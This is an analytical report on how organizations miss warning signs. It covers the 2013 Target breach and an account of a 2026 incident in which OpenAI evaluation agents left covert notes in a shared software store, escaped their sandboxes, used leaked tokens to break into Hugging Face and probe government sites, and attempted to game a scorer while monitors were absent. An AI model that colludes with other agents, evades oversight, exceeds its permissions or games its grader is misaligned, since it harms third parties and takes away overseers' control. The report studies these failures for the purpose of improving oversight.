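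The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) traces the attack step by step. The committee's majority staff wrote it before Target had finished its own investigation, and relied on press reports and outside analyses. Much of its account of the alerts comes from one Bloomberg Businessweek article with mostly unnamed sources. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, gave the company's version in his testimony to the committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2014), on the date of the staff report.

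| Date in 2013 | What the intruders did | What Target's tools and staff did |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Entered the network | No known response |
| November 15 to 28 | Tried their software on a few registers | Antivirus software detected malicious behavior on a server around November 28 |
| November 30 | Had infected most registers, and installed software to move the data out | A detection tool sent its first alerts about the same server |
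| December 2 and 3 | Updated that software and began sending data out | The tool sent more alerts |
| December 12 | Were still collecting data | The Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity |
| December 15 | Lost their access | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the software |

The detection tool came from the security company FireEye and cost $1.6 million, according to the Star Tribune, which cites Bloomberg. On November 30 its alerts went to a Target security team in Bangalore. The team read them and notified the company's security operations center in Minneapolis, where staff watch the network and decide which alerts to pursue. The staff there judged that the warning "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to a company spokeswoman.

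In the sequence from record to action, the response to this warning failed at understanding, because staff saw an alert about malicious software but did not recognize a theft in progress. The stolen data reportedly did not start leaving the network until December 2, so a quick response to the first alerts might have kept it inside, even though most of the registers were already infected.

Accounts differ on why nobody followed up. Mark Lanterman, a forensic expert, told the Star Tribune it was "shocking that it could have been prevented". Target presented the decision not to follow up immediately as a professional judgment that it was re-examining. Its spokeswoman also said staff had "evaluated and acted upon" the activity, which is hard to reconcile with that decision.

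Accounts also differ on how much the alert revealed. Bloomberg called the alerts urgent, and the tool had reportedly identified the addresses of the servers to which the thieves would send the data. But the alert carried the generic label "malware.binary". In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, two security experts explained that staff typically don't get excited about such alerts because they come with little information. Both descriptions could be true if staff had to look beyond the label to find the useful details. The Senate Commerce Committee does not establish whether anyone in Minneapolis connected the alert with the antivirus warning about the same server two days earlier, which would have made the two harder to dismiss.

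The tool could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had turned this function off. The committee's staff treat this as a missed chance. But the two security experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turn it off, because the tool sometimes mistakes harmless data for malicious software and can halt email and web traffic. Turning it off seems reasonable for a retailer in the Christmas season, though it meant that every alert needed a person with enough time to judge it.

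### How many alerts, and how few matter

Mulligan testified that Target logged more than a billion events on an average day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred for the security staff, who opened dozens of cases. If "a few hundred" means 300, the staff received a new event about every five minutes, day and night, and more than 99.9999 percent of the logged events never reached a person.

The experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer thought Target probably received hundreds of alerts like "malware.binary" a day. They were estimating from their experience with the tool, so this is weaker evidence than Mulligan's totals. One of them, Shane Shook, said of Target's team, "They get so many that they just don't respond to everything."

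Data from another organization support the general point. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022 from the security operations center that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. That is about 79,000 alerts a day. Ten people, each working an eight-hour shift, would have less than four seconds to read each alert.

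Real attacks were far rarer than alerts. Yang (2024), in slides for the study, counts 227 reports of true attacks at the center from 2002 to 2022, or about 11 a year. Dividing one count by the other would be misleading, because they cover different periods and one attack can set off many alerts. A research center with an open network may also attract more attempted break-ins than a retailer does. Still, nearly all the alerts on a typical day at the center must have been unrelated to a successful attack.

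Many of these alerts may have been accurate. An alert can correctly report an attempted attack that failed, or legitimate activity that happened to match a rule, and neither needs an urgent response. Figures like the one in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) should therefore be treated with caution. That paper is a qualitative study of how security staff see their alarms, so the 99 percent shouldn't be read as a measured false alarm rate.

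Staff who see mostly harmless alerts learn to expect the next one to be harmless too, an effect known as alert fatigue. Such alerts are close to what Vaughan calls a routine signal. Unlike the shuttle engineers, security staff may have no theory about why the alerts are harmless and may know only that they usually are. That expectation is normally correct, so someone who closed every alert unread would rarely be wrong until an attack occurred. Likewise, an AI monitor that reads agents' transcripts would usually be right if it passed every one as harmless, because most of them are.

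### The hindsight objection

The companies' best defense is that the crucial alert stands out only in hindsight. John Allspaw, who works in web operations, develops this argument in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a commentary on the SEC's order. He argues that listing what people failed to do cannot explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. He asks whether the SEC's paragraph about the 97 emails would read differently if there had been one, or 10,000. He would also want to know whether Knight's system had sent such emails before and whether the recipients trusted them.

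Allspaw has a similar complaint about the rule Knight broke, which required controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. Knight presumably thought its controls were reasonable on July 31, and they became unreasonable only after the loss. Richard Cook, whose work on system failures Allspaw cites, adds in a comment that warning people about hindsight bias does not remove it. If so, investigators can't correct for it just by trying to be fair.

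Another commenter, JC, disputes this. The SEC adopted its rule in November 2010, almost two years before the accident, and the rule required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders above preset capital limits. Seeing that SMARS lacked these controls did not require knowing what would happen on August 1. Allspaw answers that the rule left firms to decide what was "appropriate", and that ten firms would give ten answers. Firms may differ on where to set a limit, but that is a weak excuse for not connecting the router to any firm-wide limit.

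The hindsight objection is therefore a strong defense of the Knight employees who ignored an email nobody had told them to read, and a fairly strong defense of a security analyst in Minneapolis who closed one vague alert among hundreds. It is a much weaker defense of the managers who chose to rely on people as the only safeguard, because they could have known in advance how many alerts those people received and how fast the systems could do damage.

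A fair test of the analyst's judgment would compare the alerts of November 30 with the others on the same screen that day. If dozens looked just as bad and turned out to be harmless, closing the November 30 alerts was reasonable. The Senate Commerce Committee had no such comparison for Target, and the SEC's order does not give the number of reject emails on an ordinary morning at Knight. A company that runs AI agents could make the comparison if it kept every transcript along with the reviewers' decisions. Investigators could then pull the alerts closed on the same day and ask people who don't know the outcome to judge them again.

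## OpenAI, May to July 2026: three sightings of one problem

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to do this and took about a week to find out. Unlike at Knight Capital, where nobody had the job of reading the warnings, staff at OpenAI had already noticed parts of the behavior behind the break-in three times, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

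Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. On August 26, it published a technical report on the incident and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, three outside researchers, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety group), published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report focuses on what the agents did from July 7 to 13. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope, so the researchers did not check OpenAI's account of which employees knew what.

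### Notes in a software store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and gave many of them the same login.

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not do. On May 8 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but accidentally left a file behind. On May 12 another agent, which was missing a protein database file, guessed that other agents might have it. In its chain of thought it considered leaving a note and added, "but likely no." It then left one in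 the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

From May 13, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the store became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents used the login OpenAI had given them, so they did not need a security flaw. That may have made the notes harder to spot, since each was a file that an authorized user had saved in a permitted system.

By May 26, agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. That day, agents in an unrelated project found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly, and used them to set up files and a small program on the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026) describes agents hijacking user accounts and probing the site for vulnerabilities that month. OpenAI has found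 no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. Still, by the end of May its agents had contacted one another, reached the internet without permission and used strangers' Hugging Face accounts, and the July attack combined all three.

### Who noticed what

Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI's account includes both signs it missed and signs it noticed but did not act on.

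Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. So someone had read the warning and understood at least that the agents were breaking the rules. Accounts differ on what the team did next. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that staff decided not to interfere or report it to their superiors. Lemieux and Abouzeid, as noted earlier, wrote that the team did escalate it. OpenAI's two August publications don't settle this, because they don't identify the team or disclose whom it told. OpenAI does report that the leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board. The warning therefore failed at escalation, either because the team told nobody with authority or because the person it told took it no further.

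The second sighting came a month later, during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On June 26 agents taking the test used another flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access to it, and created two administrator accounts that evening. On June 27 a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

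This warning got further than the first. The tool recorded it, people read it, and they seem to have understood where it came from, but the staff involved in the decision let the run continue. OpenAI wrote its description two months later, so the words "message board" may reflect what it learned afterward, and "advised" doesn't make clear whether someone more senior made the decision. The responders also may not have known how far the agents had got. OpenAI first mentions finding an unauthorized account in its description of July 5, when responders looked again.

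The agents used their new access for another week, until their heavy use of Artifactory put it out of service late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorized account and to add-ons that let the agents run their own commands. This time OpenAI responded the same day, taking the store offline, saving a copy of its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. By July 6 it had blocked the known flaw, brought a rebuilt store online and told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

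The responders had dealt with a break-in to a server. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders did not fully understand this third warning, although some of the company's employees had apparently understood the missing part since May.

Rebuilding Artifactory also cleared the board, which OpenAI calls a side effect. In the old messages, agents asked one another for files and shared ways around the rules. These messages probably survived in the storage that responders had preserved, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone read them before July 19. Its timeline also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory within twelve hours of its return, but doesn't indicate that anyone noticed them at the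 time.

Repairing the server and clearing the board did not solve the whole problem, because part of it was now in what the agents' model had learned. The agents that set up the next board ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and its route to the internet were in use. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that, as training went on, agents had increasingly shared data through unauthorized channels and probed the systems around them. Training had sometimes rewarded them for the probing.

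| Date | Who noticed | What they recognized | What they did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An unidentified internal team | An agent using the board; forbidden internet access | Not disclosed | Passing on |
| June 27 | Security responders and on-call staff | Agents using the board and scanning the network | Advised that the run could continue | Acting |
| July 5 and 6 | Security responders and their leaders | A break-in to the software store | Rebuilt the store and blocked the known flaw | Understanding |
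| July 19 | Security responders | Unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Began stopping the runs | None, but the intrusion was over |

### The second board and the break-in

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, about a day after the evaluations resumed, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store. That afternoon they found a new way to leave messages in it.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the main board, which shows the scale of what followed. They found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on ExploitGym used this board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or about one every six seconds. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.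 These figures exclude the board that OpenAI cleared in July, so they don't show how much there was to see in May and June.

The agents organized themselves. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE, handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

Impossible tasks also caused much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had got the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check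 this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

On July 10 an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

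Some of the agents' records described the problem in plain words. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Another, which declined to join in, called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". Either remark could have alarmed a reader with little technical training. But OpenAI picked these examples from a huge amount of text, and many messages on the board were strings of abbreviations and code names that an outsider would struggle to follow. The agents that objected were also no substitute for an employee like Boisjoly, because the objections OpenAI quotes appear in the agents' private reasoning or in messages to other agents, where no person was looking.

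From July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Responders acted on this alert the day it arrived, but they were still slower than the agents.

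### Misjudgment

Human error explains June 27 well, and more simply than structural secrecy does. If the responders knew that isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network, they had the facts, and continuing was a bad decision.

The decision is easier to understand given that ExploitGym is a hacking test, which OpenAI ran with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off. An alert that an agent in such a test is scanning a network may look like a sign that the agent is doing its job, which would be close to Vaughan's routine signal. But OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning or the number of similar alerts that evaluations set off that month. The explanation also covers only the scanning, because talking to other agents was not part of the test.

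It is also doubtful that a firmer decision on June 27 would have been enough to protect Hugging Face. In early July OpenAI did much more than the on-call staff had been asked to consider. It shut down the store, revoked credentials and rebuilt the system, but agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. Stopping the June run might have spared OpenAI an outage, but the next run could easily have gone the same way unless someone had also asked why agents meant to work alone were cooperating.

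Someone probably needed to consider the three sightings together to ask that question. The team in May saw an agent breaking the rules, the responders in June saw one evaluation misbehaving, and in July they saw a compromised server. Each has a modest explanation on its own. Together they showed behavior that had lasted at least six weeks, appeared in both training and testing, and involved many agents. OpenAI was in the same position as the wholesaler with its sixty-one invoice alerts.

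### No monitor on these evaluations

Another explanation is that OpenAI had not assigned anything to read the transcripts. Before the incident, it used AI monitors to read chains of thought from most of its internal coding agents and many of its largest training runs, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the researchers running the evaluation got no alert about what their agents were doing.

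OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards from the test, because filters that block hacking would have hidden how well the models could hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads transcripts and reports what it finds. OpenAI now requires monitoring for this kind of work and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

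That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the fact. During its retrospective reviews, OpenAI had also tuned its monitors to catch the types of behavior seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, a monitor built before July might have done worse. Someone would also have had to act on an alert, and the June alert had not been enough.

The missing monitor can therefore explain why the second board grew for eleven days without anyone at OpenAI noticing, but not what happened in late May or on June 27, when people noticed the problem without a monitor. OpenAI has not said whether its monitors covered the May training runs where the notes began. If they did, the monitors missed the notes or someone ignored the alerts, and either failure would be worse for OpenAI than having no monitor.

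### Warnings that executives heard

The most serious challenge to structural secrecy as an explanation came in September. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Business Standard's reprint (2026) adds that, according to the two employees, OpenAI introduced no further security measures.

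The article also reports that independent security researchers had found flaws that let them see OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code and users' chats. They said that OpenAI disregarded their warnings at first. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

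OpenAI disputes that it ignores employees' concerns. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports a spokesman as saying that OpenAI takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when researchers report flaws. According to employees cited in the same summary, OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made most everyday security decisions, which, if true, means a worried employee at least knew whose approval mattered.

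The Times saw the emails, which are better evidence than memories offered after a scandal. They weaken the case for structural secrecy considerably, because the warning reached people with authority, who apparently understood it and chose speed. This looks more like production pressure, which Barkett and colleagues list separately. Better reporting lines won't help an organization that knows about a gap and leaves it open, because the problem is its priorities.

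However, the emails were about weak monitoring in general. Nothing in the published account suggests that they mentioned agents leaving notes for one another, and since they were sent months before the incident, they may well predate the first note. They help explain why no monitor was running in July, but not why the leaders who responded on July 5 were unaware of something their colleagues had seen in May. The complaints from outside researchers are even less relevant, because they concerned weaknesses that human intruders could use. Still, pressure to release models may have made structural secrecy more damaging, because once executives had accepted weak monitoring, OpenAI depended on employees happening to see something strange and telling the right people.

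Pressure may also have influenced the on-call staff in June, who would have known that stopping a test could delay a release, but there is no direct evidence of this. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, also took part.

Fear of speaking up is a less likely explanation for the missed warnings than later events made it seem. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that they mishandled sensitive information. Either way, the dismissals came months after the missed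 warnings and can't have caused them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies, the three recall that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week they were fired. They had reason to criticize OpenAI, so their account is fairly good evidence that fear did not silence the team in May. Their warning is about the future, since they think that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

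On this evidence, structural secrecy explains July 5 best of the three cases. The responders acted within a day on everything they recognized, but missed what other employees had already seen. Structural secrecy explains June 27 poorly, unless the on-call staff knew much less than OpenAI's description implies. The late May case is unclear. If the team did not know whom to tell, or did not see why its observation mattered outside its own project, the case would fit Vaughan's idea closely. If the team told a manager who decided that training should continue, the case would look more like the executives' reply to the two emails.

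### What OpenAI has conceded

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its post of the same day, it wrote "should have" instead. It also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misbehavior contributed to the incident.

OpenAI's explanation is close to Vaughan's, though it doesn't use her term. It writes that new kinds of agent behavior "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognizing them can take expertise from several teams. For example, when an agent leaves a note for another agent, a security team may see a harmless file, while a team that trains models may see just another of the many ways models cheat on tasks. This account is believable but also convenient for OpenAI, because a gap between categories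 is less embarrassing than a manager who was told and did nothing.

The evidence that would decide between the two is mostly unpublished. OpenAI has described the agents' actions almost minute by minute, but its August publications contain only a few sentences about what the people involved did. They omit any messages the team sent in May, as well as the advice of June 27 and the reasons for it. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees and almost none from its models, although the post does quote the models. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out its instructions to the agents, which might show whether the agents had any acceptable way to give up on an impossible task.

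The Challenger record, by contrast, reveals the most about the people. OpenAI also had more control over its outside investigators than NASA did. It decided which dates Wijk and colleagues would cover and could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that they disclosed anything important it held back. Public officials may learn more. In August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

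OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the processes and working practices behind its response. Meanwhile, it was writing rules on which agent behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The behaviors include unauthorized communication between agents. Such a rule would clearly have required the team that saw the board in May to report it, and would have barred the on-call staff in June from treating it as a side issue.

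OpenAI calls this centralizing its incident response. It has, however, decentralized risk assessment by giving parts of that work to the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The Next Web reasonably argues in the split's defense that a central office can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Analysts who sit with the builders should also see more. But in May someone was already close enough to the agents to notice the board, and six weeks later the people in charge of the response still did not know it existed.

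## Hugging Face and public data sites: records split between organizations

OpenAI's teams worked for one company, so a single executive could in principle have learned everything they knew, but no one oversaw both OpenAI and Hugging Face. During the July break-in, OpenAI stored what its agents wrote, and Hugging Face stored traces of what they did on its servers. OpenAI's agents had written that they were attacking "HF", and Hugging Face's evidence included the network host name of OpenAI's software store. But the companies did not connect these records until July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

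### A warning ranked too low

Hugging Face already used a language model to read its security logs. The model sorts signals from the company's security tools and tries to separate real threats from everyday noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits this system with finding the intrusion by connecting several signals.

On July 27, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), by Hugo Larcher and three colleagues. It was less flattering about detection, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Several tools had produced signals, but the alert was not ranked as high as it should have been. noze infers that the signals were never combined during the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the July 16 notice. The notice and the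 fuller account are compatible if the system combined the signals into one warning but ranked it too low to page the on-call team. Hugging Face's change to its alerting also suggests this, since a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on "any day of the week".

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut off their access on Monday, July 13, according to an independent analysis, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI found that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Paging staff on Saturday could have limited the damage, though how much depends on when the warning first appeared, which the July 16 notice does not specify.

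At Hugging Face, software had detected something in the record, but the warning still waited for a person. Its ranking determined who would hear about it and how soon. Target's staff saw an alert and chose not to pursue it, whereas an alert with a low ranking can go unpursued without anyone having seen it.

The record Hugging Face later pieced together contained 17,613 actions from July 9 to 13, including the agents' preparations outside the company's systems. Of these actions, 44 percent were on the Saturday. Most of the actions failed, which made the few that mattered harder to find. Hugging Face used AI models to go through the log and estimated that this took hours, while the usual methods would have taken days.

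According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. The investigators found the rest after they worked out the disguise.

### July 16 to 21

When Hugging Face published its notice on July 16, it did not know who was behind the attack or which model the agents used. It considered that the model might be either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely available one without restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that an AI developer was testing its own model and had lost control of it.

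The notice said Hugging Face thought the agents were running on software built for security research, spread over many short-lived sandboxes. That description fits ExploitGym, and an OpenAI employee who had dealt with the compromised software store on July 5 might have recognized it, but many other security tools would also have fit. The notice included no host names or account names that readers could look up in their own logs.

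On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected by an attack that OpenAI itself had caused. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to its agents' behavior. OpenAI reports that there was no indication at the time of a connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection between their incidents on July 20, almost by accident. OpenAI's responders were examining files from an outside storage account where the agents had kept stolen data and tools. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026) calls this his favorite detail of the affair in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

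Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the host name of OpenAI's store and the same storage account. Two intruders can steal the same password, so the credentials alone did not prove that the two companies were investigating the same attack, but coincidence could hardly explain all three matches. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

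### What an earlier exchange could have revealed

If the companies had compared a short list of host names, accounts and credentials on July 17, they might have found the link three days sooner. That depends on whether Hugging Face had already found the host name, and OpenAI's report doesn't give that date. Hugging Face would have gained little, because it had cut off the agents on July 13. But OpenAI shut down ExploitGym once it understood what had happened. If it had done so on July 17, it could well have avoided a second intrusion on July 19, when its agents broke into one of its own research clusters.

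An exchange of records before the attack is harder to imagine. OpenAI's logs held relevant evidence as early as May 13, when an agent looking for a missing file tried to get it from Hugging Face with a user's exposed access token. On May 26, other agents used six more tokens. If OpenAI had reported these incidents, Hugging Face could have canceled the tokens and searched its public datasets for others. That search might have found the 14 users' credentials that the agents collected from one of those datasets in July.

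OpenAI's report doesn't suggest that anyone at the company knew about the tokens in May. Its investigators appear to have found them afterward. Hugging Face had some record of the same events, but in its logs they would have looked like requests from the tokens' owners. Even an agreement to share records would have made no difference in May, because neither company had noticed anything to share.

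After July 21, the public record was still split between organizations. Hugging Face did not name Artifactory as the agents' route to the internet in its July 27 account, but OpenAI named it the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites this as a reason the public needs details from every organization involved.

### Transluce and the public scan records

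Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but the owners of several public data sites may not have known even that. In early September, researchers reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. Volunteers then began looking for more traces. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and was sharing more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

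Transluce, a nonprofit AI oversight lab, made the most detailed of these searches. It examined urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for users and checks the pages for threats. Agents that could not reach a website themselves had urlquery open it. Many of these scans were public, so anyone could read them. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released data on tens of thousands of requests that appear to come from agents.

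Investigators could not see who had made each request, so they inferred this from the pattern of requests. On March 6, for example, someone tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The first request was direct, the next went through a service that converts web pages to text, and later ones used a much more elaborate workaround. From mid-April, the same workaround appeared in thousands of requests. Many were for data from the same sources that the agents on the wiki sought, and they dropped off on the same day as activity on the wiki.

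| Date | Target | What the agents tried | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Theme park and Thai government statistics | Ordinary retrieval in bursts | Weak; these may be different agents |
| From March 6, 2026 | Thai drug-enforcement statistics, later many other sources | Workarounds to reach blocked data | Indirect, through methods, targets and timing |
| May 25 and 26 | University of New Mexico's digital library | Hacking | No direct link to the wiki agents |
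| May 28 | Data USA, a site for US public data | Hacking | Linked to the wiki agents |
| June 20 and 21 | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Hacking | Linked to the wiki agents |

In the last three episodes, the agents were doing ordinary research and turned to hacking only after normal ways of getting the data had failed. Cable and colleagues describe the attempts as minor and found no evidence that any succeeded. Because these agents were not taking a hacking test, their attempts weaken the excuse that the ExploitGym agents hacked because they were taking one. The first episode happened on the days when a team at OpenAI was noticing forbidden internet access by its agents, although nothing shows that these were the same agents.

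The attribution to OpenAI is good for two of the three episodes, but it depends on resemblance. Cable and colleagues matched targets, tactics and timing with agents that OpenAI had acknowledged, but had no account or model name to confirm the match. Other developers' agents can behave similarly. Later entries in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* include agents built on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get around website restrictions. They also include a set of newspaper searches through urlquery whose model and operator are unknown, so using urlquery does not prove that an agent was OpenAI's. The shared end date is stronger evidence, since unrelated agents would have had no reason to stop on the same day.

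The evidence also doesn't prove that the agents learned this behavior during training. Cable and colleagues consider the progression from simple lookups in November to hacking in May consistent with learning, but a change of tasks or models could also explain it. It is also unclear when the behavior ended. Cable and colleagues found similar activity as late as September 16, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that a cryptocurrency exchange may have been a target that month.

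### What the public record missed

On September 23, the day Transluce published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had tried to break into four government websites and got into one. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents had reached non-public government information. Cable and colleagues think this incident probably overlaps with the June episode. They had seen only failed attempts in the urlquery records, but had warned that private scans or other routes could hide successful ones.

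Other outside investigators met the same limit. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours on public data and identified 55 targeted websites (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Most of the data the agents collected was public. But the company's own report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so public information could not rule out access to sensitive data. A week after its first report, Transluce described two more failed hacking attempts, against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found no access to non-public information in the public data, but that data has the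 same gaps.

Each party had part of the record of these events. A website's owner would probably have seen a visit from urlquery's scanner and taken it for a security check. urlquery had the request but not the task that led to it. Only OpenAI could have had its own agents' instructions and reasoning, if it kept them. OpenAI had not publicly reported the attempts when Transluce did, more than six months after the first clear signs. On September 25 OpenAI said it had contacted dozens of affected organizations, including governments and universities. It may have told some of them privately earlier, and the timing of Albanese's announcement suggests Australia had a source other than Transluce.

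Transluce began looking only after the wiki report in early September and published within about three weeks. OpenAI could have searched urlquery's records in the same way at any time and checked the results against its own transcripts. This makes it hard to argue that the attempts were too obscure to find, though it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about them.

### Reasons not to share

Privacy is one legitimate reason for companies to keep logs to themselves. These logs contained working passwords and pieces of other people's data. During its own investigation, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open model on its own machines and noted the benefit that no stolen credentials had left the company. Its public replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab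 agent intrusion*, omits host names and live credentials.

Trade secrets are another reason for not sharing records. OpenAI's transcripts came mostly from an unreleased model, and Hugging Face hosts the work of many of OpenAI's competitors. A company that names others too early can also harm them. Hugging Face had to clarify that the agents had exploited a customer of the cloud company Modal and had not compromised Modal itself. It later corrected its account of who had run the software the agents used there.

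These are strong arguments against handing over whole logs, but they hardly apply to the exchange that was needed in July. The link between the companies rested on a host name, an account name and two credentials. Two security teams can compare a list that short in confidence and match the credentials in scrambled form without revealing them. The *Plain English* analysis proposes that whoever is in charge of an incident should have a tested way to contact an affected third party, and that each party should keep logs from which the others can reconstruct events. The first proposal would take little work, but the second would take more and raise all the privacy problems again.

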